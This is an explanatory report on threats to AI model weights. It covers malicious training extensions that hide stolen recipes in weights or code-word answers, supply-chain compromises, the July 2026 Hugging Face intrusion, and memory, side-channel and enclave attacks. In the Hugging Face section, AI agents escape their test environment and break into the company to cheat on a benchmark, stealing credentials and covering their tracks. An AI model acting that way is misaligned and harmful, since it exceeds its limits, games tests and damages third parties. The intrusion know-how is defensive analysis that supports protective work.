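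Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. The extension targets the training recipe, the settings that control how a model learns, such as the learning rate (which determines how much each training step changes the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at a time). Companies that publish a model's weights may still keep these settings secret, because finding good ones takes many trial runs. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the search can take up to 20 days of computing on graphics processors for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

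The thief programs the extension in advance with a list of plausible values for each setting, so the extension only needs to record which value the victim chose. The experiments used 37 possible learning rates, three training methods, and four values each for batch size and two other settings. Six bits are enough to identify one of 37 options, and two bits are enough for one of three or four, so the whole recipe fits into 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 bits.

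The extension can hide these bits in two ways:

- **In the weights.** At the end of training, the extension spreads each bit over 1,024 weights, changing each by less than a millionth. Anyone who downloads the model and knows a secret number can combine the weights and read the bit. Later changes to individual weights mostly cancel out when the thief combines them, which reduces the random error by a factor of √1,024, or 32.
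- **In the answers.** The extension adds a few question-and-answer pairs to the end of training, so that the model learns to answer certain harmless-looking questions with agreed code words. The thief needs only black-box access and nine questions to recover the recipe.

The tests covered five language models, the largest being LLaMA-2-7B, in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Both methods recovered every setting correctly. Hiding the recipe in the weights barely affected the models' quality, changing their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.0024. Teaching the code words raised perplexity by less than 2 points, and often not at all.

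The recipe hidden in the weights survived up to 200 further passes through clean training data, the removal of up to half the weights, and resetting the last bit of every weight. The same steps erased a simpler version that stored each bit in a single weight. The tests did not include quantization, which usually changes individual weights far more than the hidden signal does, so it's unclear whether the recipe would survive in a model that the developer compresses before release.

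The code words were easier to remove. They survived five passes of clean fine-tuning, began to fade after ten, and degraded when the researchers removed many weights. Rahaman and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can work as a defense, but a company would have to do it on separate hardware because the compromised extension could otherwise put the code words back at the end.

The value of the stolen recipe is less certain. On one dataset, LLaMA-2-7B reached a perplexity of 11.0 with the best settings and 385.4 with settings drawn at random from the list (lower is better). But the model scored 24.6 before any fine-tuning, so the random settings made it much worse, and an experienced engineer would choose much better ones. On another dataset the gap was smaller, 8.0 compared with 11.4. The recipe also leaves out most of what a laboratory would want to protect, such as its data and data-cleaning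 methods.

Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. The researchers ran most of the experiments with scripts that imitated the extension, then confirmed some of the results with a working version in ONNX Runtime, which gives extensions unusually wide access during training, more than PyTorch does. Still, the method needs no suspicious network connection, so monitoring the company's outgoing data would not reveal it.

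The same kind of extension can also help plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret mark. An attacker normally has to slip many altered examples into the training data. In tests with image classifiers, one altered picture was enough if the extension detected it and repeatedly trained the model on it. The attack's success rate rose from between 0.1 and 3.2 percent to at least 92 percent.

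### How the defenses held up

A team can pin a package, which means telling its installer to fetch an exact version rather than the newest one. LiteLLM's official container used pinned versions in March, and its users escaped the attack. The pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, since many people received LiteLLM through another package. A team that never updates its pinned versions will miss security fixes.

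**Waiting before installing.** Companies can instead refuse any package published in the last day or so. The infected releases for which LiteLLM, Mistral and news reports give times all disappeared quickly:

| Infected release | Date (2026) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI | March 24 | About 40 minutes |
| Mistral packages on npm | May 11–12 | About 3 hours |
| Mistral package on PyPI | May 12 | About 3 hours |
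| LiteLLM on PyPI, second attack | October 21 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM containers, second attack | October 21 | About 2½ hours |

A one-day wait would have blocked all five. OpenAI was already introducing such a rule in May after an earlier incident, but had not yet applied it to the two infected devices. The company says the new settings would have prevented the download.

Waiting to install new packages works only if somebody else examines them in the meantime. A company also needs a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes, which it needs to install before criminals exploit the flaw. An attacker who expects the delay could write malware that stays inactive for a week, though it would still have to evade the security companies that scan new releases.

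**Signed releases.** A digital signature can show that a package came from a particular developer or build system and that nobody has altered it since. In March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM's infected versions directly to PyPI, so a user who accepted only releases signed by the project's build system could have rejected them.

A signature is much less useful when attackers control the build system. The malicious package in Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* had a valid record of its origin on npm. That record could correctly identify where the package was built without showing that its contents were safe. An extension like the one in *(A)iSpy* could also have a valid signature.

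**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires after a few minutes or hours is of little use to someone who finds it later. Short-lived tokens would probably have hindered the March attack, since about a week passed between the compromises of Trivy and LiteLLM. They did not stop the attackers at TanStack, who took a temporary token from a running machine and used it immediately.

The TanStack attackers got in because a job that handled strangers' code shared a cache with the job that published releases. Isolating the two jobs would have blocked that route. LiteLLM likewise ran an outside tool on a system where attackers could apparently reach its publishing credentials.

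After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its containers. Dholakia and Jaff explained the planned improvements to users in *Security Townhall Updates*. Attackers still published another infected version in October.

The second attack began in May, when someone accidentally published a master key to a platform on which LiteLLM ran AI agents. The team quickly noticed and removed the key from view, but never revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the token had unrestricted permissions. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

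Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To release fixes faster, the team had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On October 21 the attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. This time the attack also infected the official containers. A researcher at the security company Upwind raised the alarm within half an hour.

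The physical device might have stopped the attack, since a stolen token could not have replaced it. But the attacker had an owner's permissions over the code and had already overridden other protections, so might have bypassed this one too. Revoking the key in May would have been simpler. An automatic expiry date would have disabled the key when the team forgot to revoke it, and a GitHub token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage.

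None of these measures works well against an extension that is malicious from its first release, like the one in *(A)iSpy*. Five malware scanners failed to flag it, but their rules did not cover this type of program. A monitor that looked for unusual timing and activity did no better than chance. Rahaman and colleagues suggest limiting each extension to the data it needs, and repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system to check that the results match. Both are still research problems, partly because legitimate extensions also rewrite calculations and cause small numerical differences. For now, developers can disable extension features they don't use and install extensions only from suppliers they have checked.

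## From a first foothold to the protected files

A stolen key or an infected package usually gives an intruder control of one machine or account, known as a foothold. To reach the weights, the intruder then has to gain higher privileges, collect credentials, move to other machines, and find and gather the files. Intruders often repeat these steps several times, since each new machine may hold credentials for the next.

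### How intruders get deeper

Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than the foothold came with, usually those of an administrator, who can read every file on the machine. The intruder may exploit a flaw in the operating system, or may find that someone gave the program too many permissions. One machine often runs many containers, and an intruder who breaks into one normally sees only what is inside it. An administrator of the whole machine can normally read every container's files and memory, which on an inference server include the model's weights.

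The intruder also collects credentials. Programs need keys to reach databases and storage, so someone who controls a program can often find keys in its settings or memory. Cloud companies also run a service that gives each rented machine temporary credentials, and any program on the machine may be able to request them. A signing key is especially valuable because a system uses it to mark tokens as genuine, so a thief who has it can make new tokens that the system will accept. Canceling the stolen tokens doesn't prevent this, so the owner also has to replace the signing key.

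Lateral movement means moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organization. An intruder with the right credentials can log in as an employee would. A key to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which links its machines as if they were all in one building, may give the intruder a route to many of them at once.

Finally, the intruder has to find the data. File listings, internal documents and program code give clues about where it is. Intruders often gather what they want in one place and compress or encrypt it before sending it out. This is quick for documents, but a copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs 1.56 terabytes of free space, unless the intruder sends the files straight from where they are stored.

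Each step leaves traces, many of which the security company Elastic lists in its guide to detecting intrusions like the one at Hugging Face:

| Step | Typical traces | What can stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining privileges | A data-processing program opens a command line; someone creates a container with access to the whole machine's disk | Prompt updates; a ban on such containers; separate virtual machines for untrusted files |
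| Collecting credentials | One program reads many stored secrets in quick succession | Fewer secrets on each machine; blocking the cloud's credential service where programs don't need it |
| Lateral movement | Someone uses a key from a new address, or an account checks what it is allowed to do | Narrow permissions; separate networks; keys that work from only one place |
| Finding and gathering data | Unusual searches and bulk reads; new compressed or encrypted files | Fewer accounts that can read the complete files |

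Administrators do many of these things too, so a single trace is weak evidence of an intrusion. Elastic, which sells detection software, advises companies to watch for outcomes, such as a program collecting cloud credentials, even when they trust the program.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. When the company disclosed it on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI announced on July 21 that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing on hacking tasks. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. The blogger Willison (2026) called the timeline a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches" in a post named after it, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26.

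OpenAI had meant to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out of the test environment. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage of the timeline in which Hugging Face says it believes cheating was the purpose of the entire intrusion. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with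 one another were among those 198.

The agents ran the attack from an outside machine. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had published an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that let anyone run code without logging in. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in an interview quoted by Willison, that the agents had used this endpoint but had not compromised Modal's own platform.

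Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment; setting up a way to send commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through clusters |
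| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network; using stolen credentials |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out; trying to keep access; cleaning up |

The agents spent only about two and a half of these days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Roughly 12,700 of the actions took place on or after July 11.

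### From one dataset to several clusters

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. All the credentials allowed file uploads. The agent shared them with the other agents, which were working on separate tests but had found a way to leave notes for one another.

Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's machines process datasets automatically, for example to show their first rows. Elastic reports that the agents had already tried to make one of these machines fetch cloud credentials from a network address, but a list of permitted addresses blocked them. The list did not cover files on the machine, so the new dataset pointed to those files instead. At 04:38 UTC the machine opened the dataset and returned its own settings, which contained production credentials. Within 26 minutes, the agents were sharing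 the credentials.

That afternoon the agents exploited a second flaw, which let a dataset run code. Their first command ran on a processing machine at 16:07. During the attack, they ran code in 41 of the dataset service's worker programs and gained administrator access to at least one production machine.

One of the credentials the agents collected opened several clusters. It belonged to a shared tool for managing access to them, and someone had mistakenly given the tool's account unlimited rights. According to noze, the agents used it to gain administrator access at 22:43 on July 11, less than seven hours after the first command. OpenAI says they took the credential slightly later, shortly before midnight, and that they went from a single container to administrator-level access in multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

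The agents also found a signing key, which they used to make their own valid tokens, and a VPN key, which let them reach 181 devices on the company's private network.

An agent running GPT-5.6 got much less from the same code-running flaw. It obtained a processing machine's temporary credentials, but those only let it look up information about that machine and the container it was using. The system denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets. If the shared tool's account had been similarly restricted, the agents would have had to find another way to take over the clusters.

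noze concludes that the intrusion became serious because of ordinary mistakes with credentials, more than because of unknown software flaws. The agents did need the flaws to get in. But a company can't count on finding every flaw before an attacker does, whereas it can list the accounts that have unlimited rights and ask why they need them.

### What the agents reached

When Hugging Face first reported the loss of internal datasets and credentials, it was still checking whether customers' data was involved. By July 27 it had narrowed the customer content involved to five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries.

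According to noze, the agents also read an internal database but did not write to it, and network records ruled out bulk copying. Hugging Face found that the intrusion had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets, apps or packages. Its published software matched the expected digital fingerprints.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, a 16-megabyte benchmark archive and a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform.

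The accounts differ on whether the agents changed any code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes or branches in its code. OpenAI says that an agent modified a private repository and submitted the change as a draft, which triggered an automatic test. The draft was later closed and its branch deleted. In both accounts, no altered code reached a release.

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, independent research organizations, to analyze the incident. Their 91-page report covers only July 7 to 13 and focuses on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

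### Detecting the agents and removing them

Hugging Face initially credited its own AI, which sorts through security alerts and looks for connections between them, with detecting the attack. But the later timeline showed that several security systems had picked up signs of the intrusion while it was under way, and nobody had treated them as urgent. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the AI had connected the signals but failed to alert the team on call. The attack was busiest on Saturday, July 11, and the security team cut the agents' network access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

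The agents' early probes were also easy to dismiss because each was too minor to trigger an escalation, according to the security training organization SANS. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems, which agents can't easily tell from real ones. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so even one use is strong evidence of an intruder. A developer could protect weights the same way, with a folder of fake model files.

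OpenAI missed warnings too. On June 27, before the break-in, a monitoring tool reported scanning on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its models to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

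To remove the agents, Hugging Face closed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, and stopped its containers from using the cloud's credential service. It replaced the credentials that the agents had reached and began replacing others as a precaution. The wider replacement was sensible because the team could not at first see everything the agents had taken. According to noze, the agents had disguised their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team later recovered.

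Hugging Face used AI to go through the logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

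The logs also showed that the intruder was not a careful human. The signs Elastic lists include repeated attempts at things that had already worked, skilled moves followed by pointless commands, and searches that mentioned the benchmark. These clues may be less useful against criminals, who can program their agents to behave more discreetly.

### A test on a hardened network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a more controlled experiment in which it gave OpenAI's models access to Zero Energy, a simulated IT network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the simulation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that AISI expected it to withstand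 attack for some time.

AISI's simulated network Zero Energy had stronger protection than its earlier ones and, unlike them, no deliberate weaknesses for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

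Models improved quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

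The test's lack of defenders matters most, because an attack that sets off many alarms can work well when nobody responds. The test may therefore exaggerate what a model could do against an alert security team. But some real companies don't watch their systems closely on a weekend night, and although Hugging Face had a security team, the agents spent more than two days in its systems.

Other tests show that current models still have limits. The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

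### Cheaper intrusions, and the distance to the weights

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about a sixth of the $1,000 budget for the weakest attacker in RAND's 2024 study. This comparison covers only computing costs, and an attacker would also need a similarly capable model that would not refuse the task. An attacker with such a model could afford to try many targets, or the same target many times.

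Hugging Face similarly concludes from its own case that agents make small mistakes more dangerous. A capable person could have found the same weaknesses, but agents can test many more paths and replace a failed one almost immediately. A key with too many permissions might once have gone unnoticed for years, but agents can find and use it within hours.

Less capable models can be enough for attacks on real companies. The NCSC said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised companies to expose fewer systems to the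 internet and install security fixes within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

Neither case tested the theft of a large model. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and the largest file size OpenAI reports is 731 megabytes. Kimi K3's files are more than 2,000 times larger. AISI simulated a company's IT network, which has little in common with a leading AI developer's training cluster.

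In a third episode, on July 19, agents in another OpenAI test gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's own research infrastructure, along with tokens for a service that stores its secrets. OpenAI does not say that the agents reached any weights. When it shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, it moved the saved copies of that model's weights from their original locations into restricted storage.

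An intruder with this much control could probably read any unencrypted weights on the cluster's machines. If the weights were encrypted, the intruder would also need the keys or a way to read the model while it was running.

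## Reading a model whose files are encrypted

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in a copied backup, unless the thief also has the key. It protects a running model much less, because processors normally need unencrypted weights to calculate with. The server therefore decrypts the weights into memory and keeps them there while the model answers users. Some methods calculate directly on encrypted data, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that they are often too slow for language models.

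Software with enough privileges can therefore read the weights without accessing the encrypted files. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the possible readers, including the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines), another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access.

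### Models in mobile apps

Phone apps are the easiest case because the attacker owns the phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. In 602 of them (41 percent), the model was unencrypted, so anyone could get it by unpacking the app.

The researchers then ran 82 apps whose models appeared to be encrypted and watched their memory with a widely used inspection tool. By default, the tool copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, because by then the app had fully decrypted its model. The researchers got the model to run in only 29 apps, partly because many others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 29, or 62 percent (the paper gives 66). Many apps license the same models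 from the same suppliers, so the recovered models affected 347 apps.

One loan app encrypted each model, then encrypted them again as a package. This didn't help, because the app had to undo both layers before using the models. The recovered models listed in the study were small, from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and did jobs such as recognizing faces and reading identity cards. A license for such a model could cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard back from five, two of which had no practical way to protect their models.

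Some developers compile a model into machine code, which leaves no separate model file to copy. *NeuroScope*, a 2025 study by Wu, Zou and colleagues, reverse engineered models on small devices by observing them as they ran. One was a proprietary model built with a closed-source compiler.

### Rebuilding a model from a memory snapshot

On a server, the weights are usually in the graphics processor's memory, stored as long runs of numbers with no markers between layers. The description of the model is in the computer's main memory. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, built a tool that combines the two. They designed it for investigators who need to examine a model that has changed since its release, such as a self-driving car's model that keeps learning on the road.

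The tool starts with a snapshot of each memory. It searches main memory for the object that represents the whole model, then follows its links to the layers. For each layer, it finds the expected dimensions and the address of the weights. It checks that the right number of values is at that address and discards outdated copies. Finally, it loads the weights into a new model with the same structure.

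Oygenblik and colleagues tested five model designs in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another program for training and running models. The tool recovered every weight in all 30 models, and the rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, depending more on the software than on the model's size. One design with 16.5 million weights took 95 seconds in a version of PyTorch and more than four hours in a version of TensorFlow.

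The largest model had 94.6 million weights, about 30,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. A model the size of Kimi K3 is spread over many processors, so an intruder would need a snapshot from each and have to work out how the parts fit together. The method also relies on the software being standard and undisguised. But an intruder who can run code inside the inference program may not need to reconstruct anything, because the program already has the location of every weight.

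The weights of a custom design are hard to reuse without the code that defines its layers. A follow-up paper, *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, presented at a 2026 security conference), describes a tool that recovers that code as well as the weights. As a defense, *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scrambling the layout of weights in graphics memory on machines that serve models. The inference program must still be able to find the weights, so an intruder who can read everything on the machine could look for the information the program uses to locate them.

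### Spying from a shared graphics processor

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the model may be able to read the model's data without controlling the whole machine. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that graphics processors from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not always clear local memory, a small, fast working area, between programs. The next program could read what the last one had left there without any special privileges.

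On one AMD processor, each layer a model ran leaked about 5.5 megabytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters ran 33 layers per query, so a listening program could collect about 181 megabytes per query. Roughly 80 megabytes of that were weights. This was less than 2 percent of the model, but it was enough for an attacker to identify which public model the victim was using and then download the rest.

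The attacker could also read the model's answers. The input to the last layer was only 4 kilobytes and fit entirely in local memory. With that input and the public weights, the attacker could repeat the last calculation and obtain each word, with occasional errors. The attack would not work this way on a secret model, because the attacker would have no public copy to supply the missing weights.

By February 2024, Apple had fixed some of its devices, and Qualcomm and the chipmaker Imagination had released updates. AMD's devices were still vulnerable. NVIDIA, whose processors run most large models, said its devices were not affected.

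*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until bits in neighboring parts flip. By corrupting the right bits, a program can gain access to other programs' data anywhere in the graphics processor's main memory. The attack used this access to copy weights from a language model running on the same processor. The paper then compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. Fine-tuned versions matched their original family with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

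The researchers used the copied weights only to identify the model and left rebuilding a working copy to future research. Still, an attacker who can read all of graphics memory is much closer to stealing a secret model than one who can read only leftover data. Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's graphics processor. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud companies were unlikely to let strangers share a processor without strict separation, and a developer can rule out sharing by renting or buying whole machines.

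### Inferring the architecture from the cache

A program can also learn about a model without reading any of its data. In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas inferred the architecture of image-recognition models from how the models used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Programs on the same chip often share a cache, so a spying program can fill part of it with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out.

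These delays reveal the sizes of matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of a model. Software multiplies large matrices in blocks chosen to fit the cache. If the spy knows the block size, it can count the blocks and estimate the matrix's dimensions.

The dimensions correspond to the model's settings. In the simplest type of layer, the weight matrix has one row per input and one column per output, and each layer needs one multiplication. Counting the multiplications therefore gives the number of layers. A convolutional layer slides small square filters over an image. The software arranges these filters in a matrix with one row per filter, where:

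**number of columns = input channels × (filter width)²**

A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up the layer's input, such as the red values in a color picture. If the previous layer produced 64 channels and the matrix has 576 columns, each filter is √(576 ÷ 64) = 3 numbers wide.

For VGG-16, an image model, the attack reduced more than 5.4 trillion possible architectures to 16, few enough that an attacker could realistically train and compare them. For ResNet-50, which has more complicated connections, it reduced more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512.

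Weights are much harder to get this way than the architecture. The processor usually performs the same steps in the same order whether a weight is 0.2 or 0.7, so the pattern in the cache depends on the size of the matrix and hardly at all on the values in it. An intruder would also have to recover billions of separate weights, which is far more information than an architecture that a short file can describe.

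Yan and colleagues attacked models running on ordinary processors, but large language models mostly run on graphics processors. The attacker had to get a program onto the same chip and know which mathematical software the victim used. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA now restricts precise timers and performance-monitoring tools in its processors' protected mode, partly to prevent such timing leaks.

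### Confidential computing

This protected mode is part of confidential computing, which aims to keep data secret even from the people who run the machine. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that other software can't read. On a server this is usually a whole virtual machine. A developer can use it to protect weights as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate computer.
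2. The server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the main operating system never receive.
3. The processor makes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor provides a similar signed report. This is called attestation.
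4. The developer's computer checks the signatures and the fingerprint. If they match approved hardware and software, it sends the key, and the protected machine decrypts the weights.

An intruder with administrator rights on the server can still shut down the virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory. If the intruder changes the software before it starts, the fingerprint no longer matches and the virtual machine doesn't receive the key.

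The protection doesn't cover flaws in the approved software. If an inference program has a flaw that lets strangers run code, as NVIDIA's Triton did, their code runs inside the protected area with the decrypted weights. Confidential computing reduces the amount of software a developer has to trust, but the trusted software still needs prompt security fixes.

Asad and Grunseid describe the weights in the graphics processor's memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the hardware blocks outside access to this memory without encrypting it. Their measurements fit this account, since calculations inside the processor ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed.

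### What the protection costs

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the main processor and the graphics processor, because everything that crosses has to be encrypted. Both studies measured it on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips:

| Task | Chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Running a model with 229 billion parameters, tuned software | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
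| The same model | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Running a model, poorly suited settings | B200 | 30–40% |
| Running a model, various settings | B300 | 13–27% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |

The large differences come mainly from software. On a B200, each command to the graphics processor took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a synthetic test, sending the 181 commands for one step separately made the step 2.4 times slower, but sending them as a single package made it only 4 percent slower. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

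Faster chips can make the slowdown from encryption worse. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on a slower Blackwell chip and 26 percent on the B300, because the calculations sped up and the encrypted transfers didn't. Larger workloads help by spreading out the fixed overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on the older H200 shrank as the server processed longer inputs and more requests at once.

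Both Blackwell studies come from companies that work on confidential computing, and many of the B300 figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight graphics processors. Their combined memory would be slightly too small for Kimi K3. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. For a model that fits on one server, though, a performance loss of a few percent seems achievable if the developer has engineers who can tune the software.

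### How researchers have broken it

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around confidential computing. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes several attacks that use only software:

| Attack or flaw | Year | What it affected | Physical access needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | AMD's protection against tampering with memory | No |
| Heckler and TDXdown | 2024 | Intel's protected virtual machines | No |
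| HyperTheft | 2024 | Model weights, through patterns in encrypted memory | No |
| AMD microcode flaw | 2025 | The check on updates to the processor's internal instructions | No |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | 2025 | Systems with DDR4 memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Recent Intel and AMD systems with DDR5 memory | Yes |

The software attacks generally require control of the host machine, but the weakness is still serious because an intruder who has become administrator may have that control. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with updates, and a developer can refuse to send its key to a processor that lacks them.

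TEE.fail is an attack that is harder to fix. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. The data is encrypted, but the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted result. SC Media reports that researchers used this regularity to extract secret keys. The equipment costs about $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the core of the operating system.

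The stolen keys include the ones that sign attestation reports. An attacker can use them to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and a developer's computer would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's system is also affected because it relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use confidential computing.

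Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Their position is reasonable for a developer with guarded, locked server rooms, where few people could install such a device unnoticed, but much less reassuring for one that keeps its weights in someone else's data center. As Schneier points out, secure enclaves (another name for these protected areas) are supposed to resist people with physical access.

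### Splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware

Phones and other small devices often have a secure area as well, but it is usually too small and slow to run a whole model, so researchers have tried splitting the work. The developer scrambles the weights and gives them to the device's ordinary graphics processor, which does most of the calculation. The secure area holds the information needed to correct the results.

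This works because most of a model's calculations are linear, which means that the processor can work on parts separately and add the results. For example, the secure area can hide an input *x* by adding random noise *m*. With weights *W*, the graphics processor calculates:

**W(x + m) = Wx + Wm**

The secure area computes *Wm* in advance and subtracts it, leaving the correct answer. It shouldn't reuse the noise carelessly, because subtracting two inputs hidden with the same noise cancels the noise. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* examines weaknesses in systems that reuse precomputed noise to save time.

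Hiding the weights themselves is harder. One scheme, NNSplitter, changes only about 0.002 percent of them, chosen to do the most damage to the model. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains why this fails. A trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, but the altered weights show up as clusters, so an attacker can find them and retrain only those.

Scrambling every weight may not be enough either. Developers often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which leaves many of its weights similar to the originals. Some schemes shuffle groups of weights and multiply each group by a secret number. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so an attacker can match each group to the one in the public model with the most similar direction and undo the scrambling.

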